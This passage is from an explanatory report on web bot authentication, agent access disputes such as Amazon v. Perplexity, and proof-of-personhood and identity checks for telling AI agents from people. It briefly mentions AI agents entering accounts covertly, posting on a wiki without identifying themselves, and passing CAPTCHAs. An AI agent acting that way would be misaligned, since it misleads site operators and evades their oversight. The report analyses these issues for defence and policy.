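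2. The agent adds three lines to each request it sends. One gives the address of the key, another lists the parts of the request that the signature covers and when it expires, and the last contains the signature.
3. The service fetches the key from that address, or uses a copy from an earlier visit, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the service applies its own rules to that address. It can admit the agent, slow it down or block it, as it might already do with a network address.

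A service can also refuse an unsigned request and ask the visitor to sign it.

Meunier and Major explain why existing ways of identifying agents don't work well. Anyone can copy an agent's name. Cloud network addresses belong to the hosting company, and an operator has to pay a lot to get its own. Sharing a password with each site is practical only for a few partners, and it becomes less secure as more sites are added, because shared passwords are hard to replace. Agents sometimes have to call themselves Chromium so that pages display correctly, and a signature would let them do that and still identify their operator.

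The signature must cover at least the name of the site and the address of the key. If it covers only these, it is tied to the site but not to a particular request, so anyone who obtains a signed request can reuse the signature on any page of that site until it expires. Because web traffic is normally encrypted, they would probably need access to a relay or a server's logs. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours. According to the explainer *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare recommends about a minute.

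An agent can also sign the page address and the type of request, but the proposal doesn't require it to sign the contents of a form. Most automated visitors only fetch pages, and signing contents would slow some of them down. In a sign-up, though, the form matters most, so a service that lets signed agents register should probably require a signature that covers it. Otherwise, someone could attach an old signature to a new application.

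Services also have to record which address each key came from. Otherwise, they may accept an attacker's key as another company's and blame that company for the attacker's requests. The company has no way to notice this.

### An unfinished standard

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published its first version of the main document in September 2026. *Web-bot-auth* gives 30 April 2026 as the group's deadline for submitting its specifications for approval, so the work is at least several months late.

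Some operators have started signing anyway. Meunier and Major note that some agents in use still send an older form of one of the lines. Cloudflare checks signatures in its firewall and bot-management products, but accepts only one type. Arkose found no verified identity in 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions, which suggests that few agents sign.

For now, a service can infer almost nothing from a missing signature. If the agent the credential stuffers impersonated had signed all its requests, the marketplace could have refused every unsigned visitor using that agent's name, but if the agent signed only some of them, the same rule would also have blocked real customers.

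### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature proves that whoever signed the request holds a key published at a certain address. Meunier and Major state that it doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether it has permission for what it is doing. If the address is on a well-known company's domain, the service can reasonably conclude that the agent belongs to that company. An unfamiliar address only lets the service recognize a returning visitor.

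An operator can also abandon one address and start again with another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because it is for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests". New addresses cost very little, since one domain can have any number of subdomains, and each can publish its own key and count as a separate signer. If a forum allowed every new signer five accounts, an attacker with 1,000 subdomains could open 5,000 accounts for the price of one domain. Signatures don't solve Douceur's problem, because they make names hard to forge but don't limit how many an operator can have. A service should therefore give an unknown signer no more than it gives an unsigned visitor, and count all the subdomains of a domain together.

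Even the signature of a well-known operator doesn't help a service count people. If 1,000 people ask the same company's agent to join a forum, their applications all carry the same address, but so would 1,000 applications from a single customer. A forum that allows each operator 100 sign-ups a day can't tell whether it is turning away 900 real people or letting in 100 false accounts.

The agent's company could solve this by adding a signed customer number to each request. Meunier and Major allow extra signed information but don't define any for this purpose. The forum would then depend on the company to keep count of its customers, much as PyPI depended on Microsoft. The company could give each site a different number for the same customer, so that sites couldn't use the number to track people across the web.

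Abusive agents don't have to sign. They can use an ordinary browser without identifying themselves, so a service still needs all its other checks for unsigned visitors. A signature mainly lets the service skip those checks for some agents and know whom to complain to. If OpenAI's test agents had signed their posts on the dormant German wiki, the moderator would at least have known that the posts came from OpenAI.

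A service could treat its applicants roughly as follows:

| Applicant | What the service knows | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Valid signature from a well-known operator | Whose agent it is, but not whose account | Skip the CAPTCHA, keep the email or phone check |
| Valid signature from an unknown address | Whether it has visited before | Usual checks until it has a good record |
| Name of an operator that always signs, but no valid signature | Almost certainly an impostor | Refuse |
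| No signature and no name | Very little | Usual checks |

### Who decides which agents get in

Meunier and Major leave each site to decide which operators are trustworthy, and provide no way for one site to share its opinion of an agent with another. A companion proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish a card with their identity, purpose, expected number of requests and keys. Its registry would list the kinds of information a card can contain, not approved agents. Operators fill in their own cards, so the stated purpose is no more reliable than an applicant's statement on a Mastodon server.

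A large shop can investigate a few dozen operators, but a volunteer who runs a forum can't, and will probably leave the decision to whichever company already filters the forum's traffic. The proposal allows this, since a company that relays a site's traffic can check signatures for it. The danger is that Cloudflare and a few similar companies would become gatekeepers. The maker of a new agent can't negotiate with a million sites, so it would need approval from the companies that filter their traffic, which could charge for it or favor their own customers. Someone who runs a homemade agent would need a domain, a key and a reputation to get the same treatment as a customer of Google.

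The proposals' authorship will not reassure anyone worried about this. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google, and *web-bot-auth* lists people from Cloudflare and Amazon as co-authors of the card proposal. Google has its own agents, and Amazon has gone to court to keep another company's agent out of its online shop.

The design partly addresses the objection. Any operator can publish a key without permission, and any site can check it without registering. Meunier and Major present this as a benefit to small operators, which can identify themselves without buying their own network addresses. A site that disagrees with Cloudflare can check signatures itself.

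These are good answers about the protocol, but access depends mostly on default settings, which no standard controls and many site owners never change. The person who couldn't cancel a phone subscription blamed Cloudflare, but the phone company may have chosen the setting, and a customer can't easily find out who did. Network companies could make this fairer by publishing their criteria, hearing appeals from operators they refuse, and letting each site overrule them. Sites could also choose among competing lists, as mail administrators can with blocklists of spammers.

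### Amazon v. Perplexity

The biggest legal dispute over permitted agents is between Amazon and Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent, the Assistant, that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, accusing it of covertly entering customers' accounts and ignoring requests to stop, according to Country News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with". Advertising was part of Amazon's case. The company argued that it has to filter out agents' page views before it charges advertisers, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*.

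Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district court found that Amazon would probably win, because Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the customer's. The court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The appeals court put the order on hold about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), so the order seems never to have taken effect.

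On 4 August, the appeals court cancelled the order. Much depended on the route the data takes, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Comet runs on the user's computer. The Assistant sends screenshots from there to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions about where to go next. Those servers never contact Amazon's. The law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, which the judges took to mean a person, and they regarded the Assistant as a tool. They concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon.

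Perplexity had compared the Assistant to the Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address and payment details. Amazon argued that an agent does far more than a browser, and that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper. The judges didn't choose between these comparisons, but they accepted a description of the data's route from a brief by Mozilla, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and three other groups.

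The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its claim that the Assistant might not pick the best price for a customer. They wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On 18 August, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider. It argued that the ruling took away site owners' control, according to EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On*. The court refused on 10 September, which left the August ruling in place and sent the dispute back to the district court.

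The ruling doesn't give agents a general right of access. Cooley, a law firm, notes that Amazon can still sue over its terms of service, and that the result might differ for an agent that acts more independently or whose maker's servers contact the site directly. Muse might be such an agent because it runs on a rented machine in the cloud. By the judges' reasoning, a person who sends a swarm to open false accounts is also the one accessing the service, while the software's maker may not be. This is of little help to a service that can't find out who sent the swarm.

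The ruling therefore gives agent makers a reason to run their software on users' own computers, where sites have the most trouble recognizing it. Signing these agents' requests is also awkward, because a private key copied to millions of home computers would soon leak. The maker could keep the key on its own server and sign each request there, but it would then have a record of every site the agent visited.

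Operators may not want their agents to sign. Amazon complained that the Assistant didn't identify itself, but if it had, Amazon could have blocked it immediately. A site that wants agents to sign has to offer their operators something in return, such as fewer CAPTCHAs or higher limits. If it blocks agents as soon as they identify themselves, even honest operators will probably keep presenting them as ordinary browsers.

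## Proof of personhood and identity checks

A signature can identify the company behind an agent, but not how many people are behind a thousand sign-ups. To count people, a service has to ask for something that each person has only once, such as a face, a legal identity or a credential based on one of these. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Cheap checks no longer separate people from agents.
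2. A check tied to something each person has only once would stop one operator from posing as many people.
3. The abuse this prevents outweighs the cost to users.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues make the best-known version of this argument in *Personhood credentials* (2024). They propose a credential that proves only that its holder is a person, partly because they fear that services will otherwise ask everyone for identity documents such as passports. The group includes staff of OpenAI and Microsoft, which build AI systems that can pass for people online.

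### Have cheap checks failed?

Adler and colleagues find flaws in each of the existing tools. Capable AI can get past CAPTCHAs and behaviour filters. Payments exclude poorer users and don't deter the most profitable abuse. Email addresses and phone numbers aren't scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to different people. Most developments since 2024 support their assessment. For example, agents can solve most CAPTCHAs, and US phone verification codes sell for 26 cents.

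A cheap check can be useful even if it doesn't separate people from agents, as long as it makes abuse unprofitable. Phone codes would have done this to the spammers who attacked mastodon.social in 2023. Some cheap checks can still detect agents, such as analyzing how visitors type and move the mouse, though Adler and colleagues expected these to become less effective as agents learned to imitate people.

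The premise therefore holds for only some services. It is strongest where an account is worth a few dollars or more, as with a free trial of an AI service, because an attacker can pass all the cheap checks for well under a dollar in total.

### Documents and face scans

In the most familiar strong check, an applicant photographs an identity document and then takes a selfie. Software checks the document for signs of forgery, compares the two faces, and may prompt the applicant to turn their head to show that the camera is filming a live person. A specialist company usually runs the check and sees the document and the face. The service the applicant is signing up for may receive anything from their full name to just a pass or fail.

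Identity checks by photo or video rely on images, which AI can generate, rather than on a skill that agents lack. Adler and colleagues warn that AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a driver's license, and that criminals can also buy real photos of people with their passports. They think that asking someone to move their head on a video call no longer provides good evidence either. A company can verify a document more reliably by checking with the authority that issued it, or by reading the digitally signed chip in a passport, which a generated image can't imitate.

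A document check limits how many accounts a person can open only if someone keeps a record of which documents have already been used. If the checking company deletes everything immediately, the same passport can open a second account the next day. The company could keep only a hash of the document number, but someone with two passports, or a passport and a driver's license, could still open two accounts.

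### Device attestation

Many phones contain a chip with a secret key that the owner can't extract. When an app requests attestation, the phone uses this key to prove to its maker, or to the maker of its operating system, that the hardware is genuine and nobody has tampered with the software. That company signs a statement confirming this, and the service checks the signature. The signature shows the service that the phone is real but doesn't reveal who owns it. Apple or Google may learn which device requested a statement for which app.

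Checking that a sign-up comes from a real phone excludes programs pretending to be phones and agents running on rented cloud machines. It doesn't exclude an agent that operates a real phone. One phone can also open many accounts unless somebody counts them. Apple lets app developers store two bits of information about each device, which is enough to record that a phone has already had its free trial. This limits each phone to one trial, so another trial costs an attacker the price of a second-hand phone.

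People who replace their phone's operating system, often for privacy, can fail attestation even if they have done nothing wrong. In 2023, Google proposed a similar check for web browsers and dropped it within months, after critics objected that it would let a few companies decide which browsers people could use.

### Anonymous tokens

Suppose that Apple is willing to vouch for an iPhone, but its owner doesn't want Apple to know which sites they visit. Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardized in 2024, solves this with a blind signature. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It picks them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives the original number back, if everyone keeps only the remainder after dividing by n. In simplified form:

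1. The phone picks a random token t and a random number r, and sends the issuer t × r^e.
2. The issuer checks that the phone qualifies and hasn't used up its allowance. It then raises the number to the power d, which gives t^d × r, and sends this back.
3. The phone divides by r. That leaves t^d, which is the issuer's signature on t.
4. The phone later gives a site both t and t^d. The site raises the signature to the power e, checks that the result is t, and records t so that nobody can spend it again.

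The issuer never saw t, so it can't recognize the token even if the site shares it. It knows only that the phone collected some tokens. iPhones have used tokens of this kind since 2022 to let their owners skip some CAPTCHAs.

Newer designs replace a bundle of tokens with one credential that its holder can show to each site a fixed number of times, say ten times a day, without any two uses being linkable. Cloudflare suggested in 2025 that such credentials could limit the users of AI agents. The company behind an agent could give one to each customer, and a forum could then cap sign-ups per customer without learning who the customer was or revealing to the company which forum they had joined.

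Tokens let a website rely on the issuer's limit but don't add one of their own. If the issuer gives ten tokens a day to every iPhone, an attacker with 1,000 iPhones gets 10,000 a day. If it gives them to anyone who solves a CAPTCHA, they protect the website only as well as the CAPTCHA would.

### Personhood credentials

Adler and colleagues propose counting credentials, which would be scarcer than phones. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, and nobody could trace how that person used it. An issuer could be a government, a company or a community, and wouldn't have to scan anyone's body. For example, a state could offer one credential to each holder of a tax number.

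Before issuing a credential, the issuer makes sure the applicant is a person who hasn't had one before. This check involves something in the physical world, such as a visit to an office or a document that required a visit to obtain, because AI can't turn up in person. The applicant's phone then creates a secret number, s, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it.

When a credential holder joins a forum, their phone proves that it holds a certified secret without revealing which one. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The forum learns only that the new member holds one of the issuer's credentials, and the issuer learns nothing.

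One common way to enforce the limit of one account per person is for the phone to calculate a pseudonym for each service,

P = H(s, name of the service)

where H is a standard scrambling formula that nobody can run backwards. The phone also proves that it calculated P from its certified secret. If the holder tries to join the same forum twice, P comes out the same and the forum refuses. At another service it comes out completely different, so the two can't link their accounts even if they compare records. A forum that wants to allow three accounts can add a counter from 1 to 3 to the formula.

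A ban also becomes harder to escape, because the banned person's next application produces the same pseudonym. But if someone loses the phone that holds their credential and the issuer replaces it with a new secret, they get new pseudonyms everywhere and can return to services that banned them. If the issuer makes replacement difficult, honest people who lose their phones also lose their accounts. Adler and colleagues recognize this conflict and leave much of it for the designers of each system to resolve.

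They also think there should be several issuers, so that no single one can shut a person out of the internet. This loosens the limit on accounts, because if a service accepts k issuers and allows m accounts per credential, each person can have k × m accounts. At its peak, the mastodon.social attack involved 54,000 accounts an hour. With three issuers and two accounts per credential, a spammer would need the credentials of at least 9,000 people to create that many.

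| Design | What the service learns | What others learn | What limits the number of accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document and face scan | Anything from "passed" to a full name | The checking company sees the document and face | Identity documents, and fakes that pass |
| Device attestation | The device is genuine | The maker may learn which device asked, and for which app | Devices |
| Anonymous tokens | An issuer vouches for the visitor | The issuer knows who collected tokens, not where they went | Whatever the issuer counts |
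| Personhood credential | A person who hasn't joined before | The issuer knows who enrolled, not what they joined | People, times the number of issuers |

### World ID

The largest system of this kind is World ID, developed under the name Worldcoin by Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Applicants look into the Orb, a metal ball with cameras that photograph their eyes and face. The Orb converts the pattern of each iris into a code. The system splits this code among computers belonging to several organizations, which jointly compare it with everyone else's. None of them holds a complete code. If there is no match, the applicant gets a World ID. The Orb sends the encrypted photographs to the applicant's phone and deletes its own copy.

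The comparison with everyone else explains why World uses irises. If two different people's codes match by mistake with probability f, and N people have already enrolled, the chance that the system wrongly turns away an honest newcomer is

1 − (1 − f)^N

If a system compares each newcomer with 18 million enrolled people, an error rate of one in a million per comparison would produce about 18 false matches for each newcomer, so almost nobody could join. To wrongly reject no more than 1% of newcomers, the system needs an error rate below about one in 1.8 billion. Face recognition is far less accurate than this, and the required error rate falls further with every person who enrols.

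About 13 million people had enrolled in World ID by June 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and about 17.9 million by April 2026 (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). Tools for Humanity wants to verify everyone on Earth (Fortune, 2026) but has so far reached roughly one person in 450, so a service that required a World ID would lose nearly all its users.

Most of the announced uses are optional or experimental. Axios lists a DocuSign test to confirm that a person is behind a signature, a Zoom plan to guard video calls against impersonators, and a tool that reserves concert tickets for humans. Tinder was extending a pilot from Japan to the US. Okta and Vercel were working on ways to show that a person had approved an AI agent's action. In July, the World Foundation sold $52 million of its cryptocurrency to investors to expand its proof-of-human system,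 according to Dina (2026) in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*.

EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reports that the app, which World released widely in October 2026, manages three levels of World ID proof, and that only "Proof of Human" requires an Orb. Each service chooses the level it accepts, so a user who sees a World ID badge may not know whether it indicates a unique person.

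### What regulators have decided

Several countries have restricted World, mainly over its handling of biometric data. Spain and Hong Kong had banned it by mid-2025. In October 2025, Colombia's data protection authority ordered it to close there immediately and permanently and to delete its users' iris codes, according to Biometric Update's *Colombia orders World shut-down, citing biometrics compliance failures*. Nearly two million people had registered there, more than a tenth of World's total. *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin’s Iris-Scanning Operation* (Moss, 2026) reports that the order has since become final.

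Tools for Humanity tried to return to Spain in February 2026 with a new location in Barcelona. It had changed the technology since the ban and planned to reward users with subscriptions and local services instead of cryptocurrency. A formal warning from Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, led the company to postpone the launch. PPC Land reports that the warning was neither a fine nor a finding that the company had broken the law.

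The AEPD's *Advertencia* (2026), the text of that warning, disputes the company's argument that the strict rules for biometric data don't apply because it doesn't identify anybody. The agency replied that the iris code comes from a physical feature and serves to check that a person is unique and hasn't registered before, which appears to fit the legal definition of biometric data. It also doubted that users fully control data on their own phones if they can reach it only through the company's app. It noted that the law requires the least intrusive of equally effective methods, so the company would have to consider alternatives without biometrics.

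The agency seems right about the definition. A system that can recognize a returning person must hold data that singles that person out, however well it splits and encrypts that data. This applies to every issuer that promises one credential per person. It also makes Colombia's order awkward to carry out. If World deletes two million iris codes, it can no longer recognize those people, and any of them could travel abroad and enrol again. World could prevent that only by cancelling their existing IDs.

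The legal risk extends beyond iris scans. The identity company Yoti withdrew its app from Spain after a €950,000 fine over biometric data (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). Existing users could keep the app but would get no more updates. Yoti has appealed and could bring the app back if it wins.

### Rented people

All these systems check who enrols or opens an account, not who uses it afterwards. A verified person can sell a login, lend a credential, or let an agent run the account. Buyers already advertise for verified accounts, as the $150 offer in the first section shows.

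Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms", in which people pass the check and hand their accounts to AI. Their main answer is to limit the number of accounts per credential. A person could still hand over one dating profile, but a scammer does less harm with one profile than with a thousand. They also suggest making credentials expire or requiring holders to prove their identity again periodically. Anyone who sold an account would then have to stay available, much as a SIM card must be kept available if a site may send a second text message.

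However, the limit of one account per person applies to each service separately, so a seller can rent out the same credential for many services. In 2023, a World ID was reportedly for sale for about $30. If a middleman could use it to open one account on each of 100 services, each account would cost 30 cents. That is only slightly more than the price of a US phone code, which is cheap because one phone number can also be used on many services.

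The privacy protections of personhood credentials make this kind of resale harder to notice. A phone company can see that one SIM card receives codes from a hundred services, but neither the issuer of a personhood credential nor the services can see that the same credential was used at all of them. A service that discovers a rented account can ban its pseudonym but can't warn the other 99, because the same person has a different pseudonym at each.

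Sellers also lose little if they don't use the service themselves. Suspension doesn't hurt a person who has never heard of ChatPRD and lets a stranger use their one free trial there. The people most willing to sell will often be those with the least money, and a system that pays people to enrol attracts them from the start.

Still, a middleman who rents identities has to find and pay thousands of people, any of whom may cheat the buyer or reclaim the account. Identities are therefore much harder to collect than email addresses, and the limit of one per person is useful against bulk abuse, provided that a verified account isn't worth much more than the rent. The limit doesn't protect PyPI, where an attacker may need only one account. A document check might deter that attacker by revealing a name to the police, but a personhood credential is designed to keep the name hidden.

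Handing an account to an agent isn't always abuse. Adler and colleagues suggest that people could use credentials to vouch for their own agents. If each iLands owner had to attach a credential, a site could count the people behind a thousand agents and hold each owner to one limit, without learning the owners' names.

### Reddit

On 25 March 2026, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, published a plan under the heading "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Permitted bots get a label, and accounts that look automated may have to prove that a person is behind them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that these checks will be rare and that accounts that fail may face restrictions. The check concerns only who runs the account, since Reddit allows people to write posts with AI, according to Slashdot.

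For now, Reddit relies on passkeys and on face recognition such as Apple's Face ID. A passkey is a secret key that a person's device uses to log in, usually after a face or fingerprint scan, and the face data stays on the phone. Huffman said Reddit wanted to "confirm there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* reports that Reddit is also considering World ID and government document checks by outside companies, and that Reddit says it won't learn users' names and the companies won't learn their usernames.

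Huffman called Face ID the lightest method in an interview quoted in Engadget's *Reddit is weighing identity verification methods to combat its bot problem*. It is also the weakest, because it shows that someone is holding a phone but not whether that person has already verified other accounts. If each glance takes three seconds, one person could confirm 1,000 accounts in 50 minutes. At $5 an hour, that costs about $4, roughly what a CAPTCHA-solving service charges for 1,000 CAPTCHAs. The check will catch operators who run their accounts without human help, and it is little trouble for honest users.

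### OpenAI, Anthropic and others

Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organizations to verify themselves with a person's government ID before using some of its most advanced models through its API. OpenAI said it added the requirement because a small minority of developers were breaking its rules. Each ID can verify only one organization every 90 days, or about four a year. This is effectively a limit per person, which is fairly generous to honest developers but makes large pools of accounts much harder to build.

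In April 2026, Anthropic began asking some Claude users for an identity document and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that the checks help it prevent abuse, enforce its rules and meet legal obligations. It said they apply in a "small number of cases" but hasn't disclosed what share of users they affect. Users can be asked to verify their identity when they use certain capabilities or during routine account checks. Anthropic's interest in verifying users is understandable, given that it has reported thousands of fraudulent accounts.

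A company called Persona collects and holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic doesn't copy them but can look at them through Persona's system, for example to decide an appeal. It says it doesn't train models on them. Anthropic doesn't accept digital IDs such as mobile driver's licenses, although these can be harder to forge than a photographed card, and some can prove a single fact without showing the rest of the ID.

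Tinder has made the most extensive use of face checks. In 2025, it began requiring new members in some places to take a video selfie, which it compares with their photos and with other accounts. It reported that members' exposure to bad actors fell by 60% in those places. The figure is the company's own, but few other services have published any measure of the benefit.

### Checks that the law requires

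Many people first encountered identity checks because of age laws rather than bots. Since July 2025, the UK has required sites with pornography and some other harmful material to keep children out, and in December 2025 Australia barred under-16s from holding accounts on big social networks. Some US states have passed age laws too, although Wisconsin's governor vetoed one in April 2026 over the privacy risks of submitting documents and biometrics, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. Reddit says such laws may force it to ask for government ID in some places, though it would rather not.

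Identity checks and age checks can use the same software. Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude* notes that Persona also verifies ages for ChatGPT and estimates them from faces for Roblox. OpenAI therefore has one document check to prevent misuse and another to protect children, and users may find it hard to tell them apart. Anthropic's users linked age limits to ID checks when it restricted Claude to adults in September 2026. The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026) quotes one who said they would "simply cancel and use an open model" if Anthropic asked for ID, though one comment doesn't show how many people would leave.

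Age checks and bot checks require different information. For an age check, the service only needs to know that somebody is over 18, and one adult could truthfully confirm this for a thousand accounts. To stop bots, it needs to know whether that adult has signed up before. An age check that protects privacy well, by keeping no record of the person, is therefore nearly useless against a swarm. A service that has to build an age check anyway will be tempted to keep a little more information and use it for both purposes, and it should tell users if it does.

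### What strong checks cost users

According to Adler and colleagues, around 850 million people have no official identity document, and about 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Identity checks can exclude these people. Anthropic's list of unacceptable documents, for example, includes expired documents, student cards and temporary paper IDs, and a temporary paper ID may be all that a refugee has. Adler and colleagues hope that some personhood credentials will be easier to get than a passport, but a credential based on government documents would exclude the same people.

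People with valid documents can also fail identity checks. A 2024 study for the US General Services Administration tested five commercial checks on about 4,000 people. One wrongly rejected roughly 10% of people, at similar rates across demographic groups, while another rejected Black participants and others with darker skin more often. Some of these people pass after retaking the photo in better light, and Anthropic allows several attempts.

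Face recognition can also wrongly match two different people. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST found that many programs made this error 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American people than for white people. A service that uses faces to find people with several accounts would therefore wrongly flag members of these groups more often. Someone refused because they look like another user can't fix the problem by taking a new photo.

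Anonymity is harder to measure. Adler and colleagues stress that people under a hostile government must believe they are anonymous, not just be anonymous, before they will speak freely. Few users can check a zero-knowledge proof, and to most users a personhood credential will look much like any other ID. Governments could also silence critics by denying them credentials, and readers might start to dismiss anyone without one as a bot. For people who need anonymity, a document check is likely to be even more off-putting than a phone check, whatever the checking company promises.

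In October 2025, the chat service Discord disclosed that intruders had reached data held by an outside customer support company and may have seen about 70,000 users' ID photos. Many of these users had sent in their documents to appeal after Discord's automatic check misjudged their age. Correcting the mistake required a person to look at a document, which then stayed in a support system. Better software would reduce the number of appeals, but any fair check needs a way to appeal, and handling appeals requires some records.

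Earlier that year, Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated, exposed about 13,000 selfies and ID photos from its sign-up check, which it had told users it would delete. Users can't change their faces as they would a leaked password, and the leak also revealed who had joined. According to ID Tech Wire, the US Government Accountability Office has warned about the concentration of identity data at a few checking companies. A company that serves Anthropic, OpenAI and Roblox is a more attractive target than any one of them would be alone.

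### Who should have to pass them

Whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks depends heavily on how many people a service checks. Take again a service with 10,000 sign-ups a day, 500 of them abusive, and a detector that flags 95% of the abusers and 1% of everyone else. Suppose an ID check stops 90% of abusers, since the rest have rented or forged an identity, and that 10% of honest people fail it or give up.

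| Who has to show ID | Abusive accounts stopped | Honest applicants lost | Honest people asked for ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 450 | 950 | 9,500 |
| Only those the detector flags | 428 | about 10 | 95 |
| Only those flagged, if the detector misses half the abusers | 225 | about 10 | 95 |

With the good detector, checking everyone stops 22 more abusive accounts a day and loses 940 more honest applicants, or about 42 for each extra abusive account stopped. Almost no service should accept that. If agents learn to imitate people well enough to halve the detector's success, the loss falls to about four honest applicants for each extra abusive account stopped. A bank might accept that, as might a company whose free trials let strangers use expensive computing, but a forum whose main problem is advertisements still shouldn't.

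The argument for checking everyone depends on how badly detection has failed, and at present it hasn't failed badly enough for most services. Reddit and Anthropic check selected accounts, which fits these numbers, but neither has published how often it selects the wrong accounts.

A personhood credential would prevent much of the loss of privacy, because flagged applicants could prove they are human without giving their names. It wouldn't help people who can't get one or who don't trust the issuer. A service can turn away fewer of them by letting flagged applicants choose between presenting a credential, showing an identity document and messaging a moderator.
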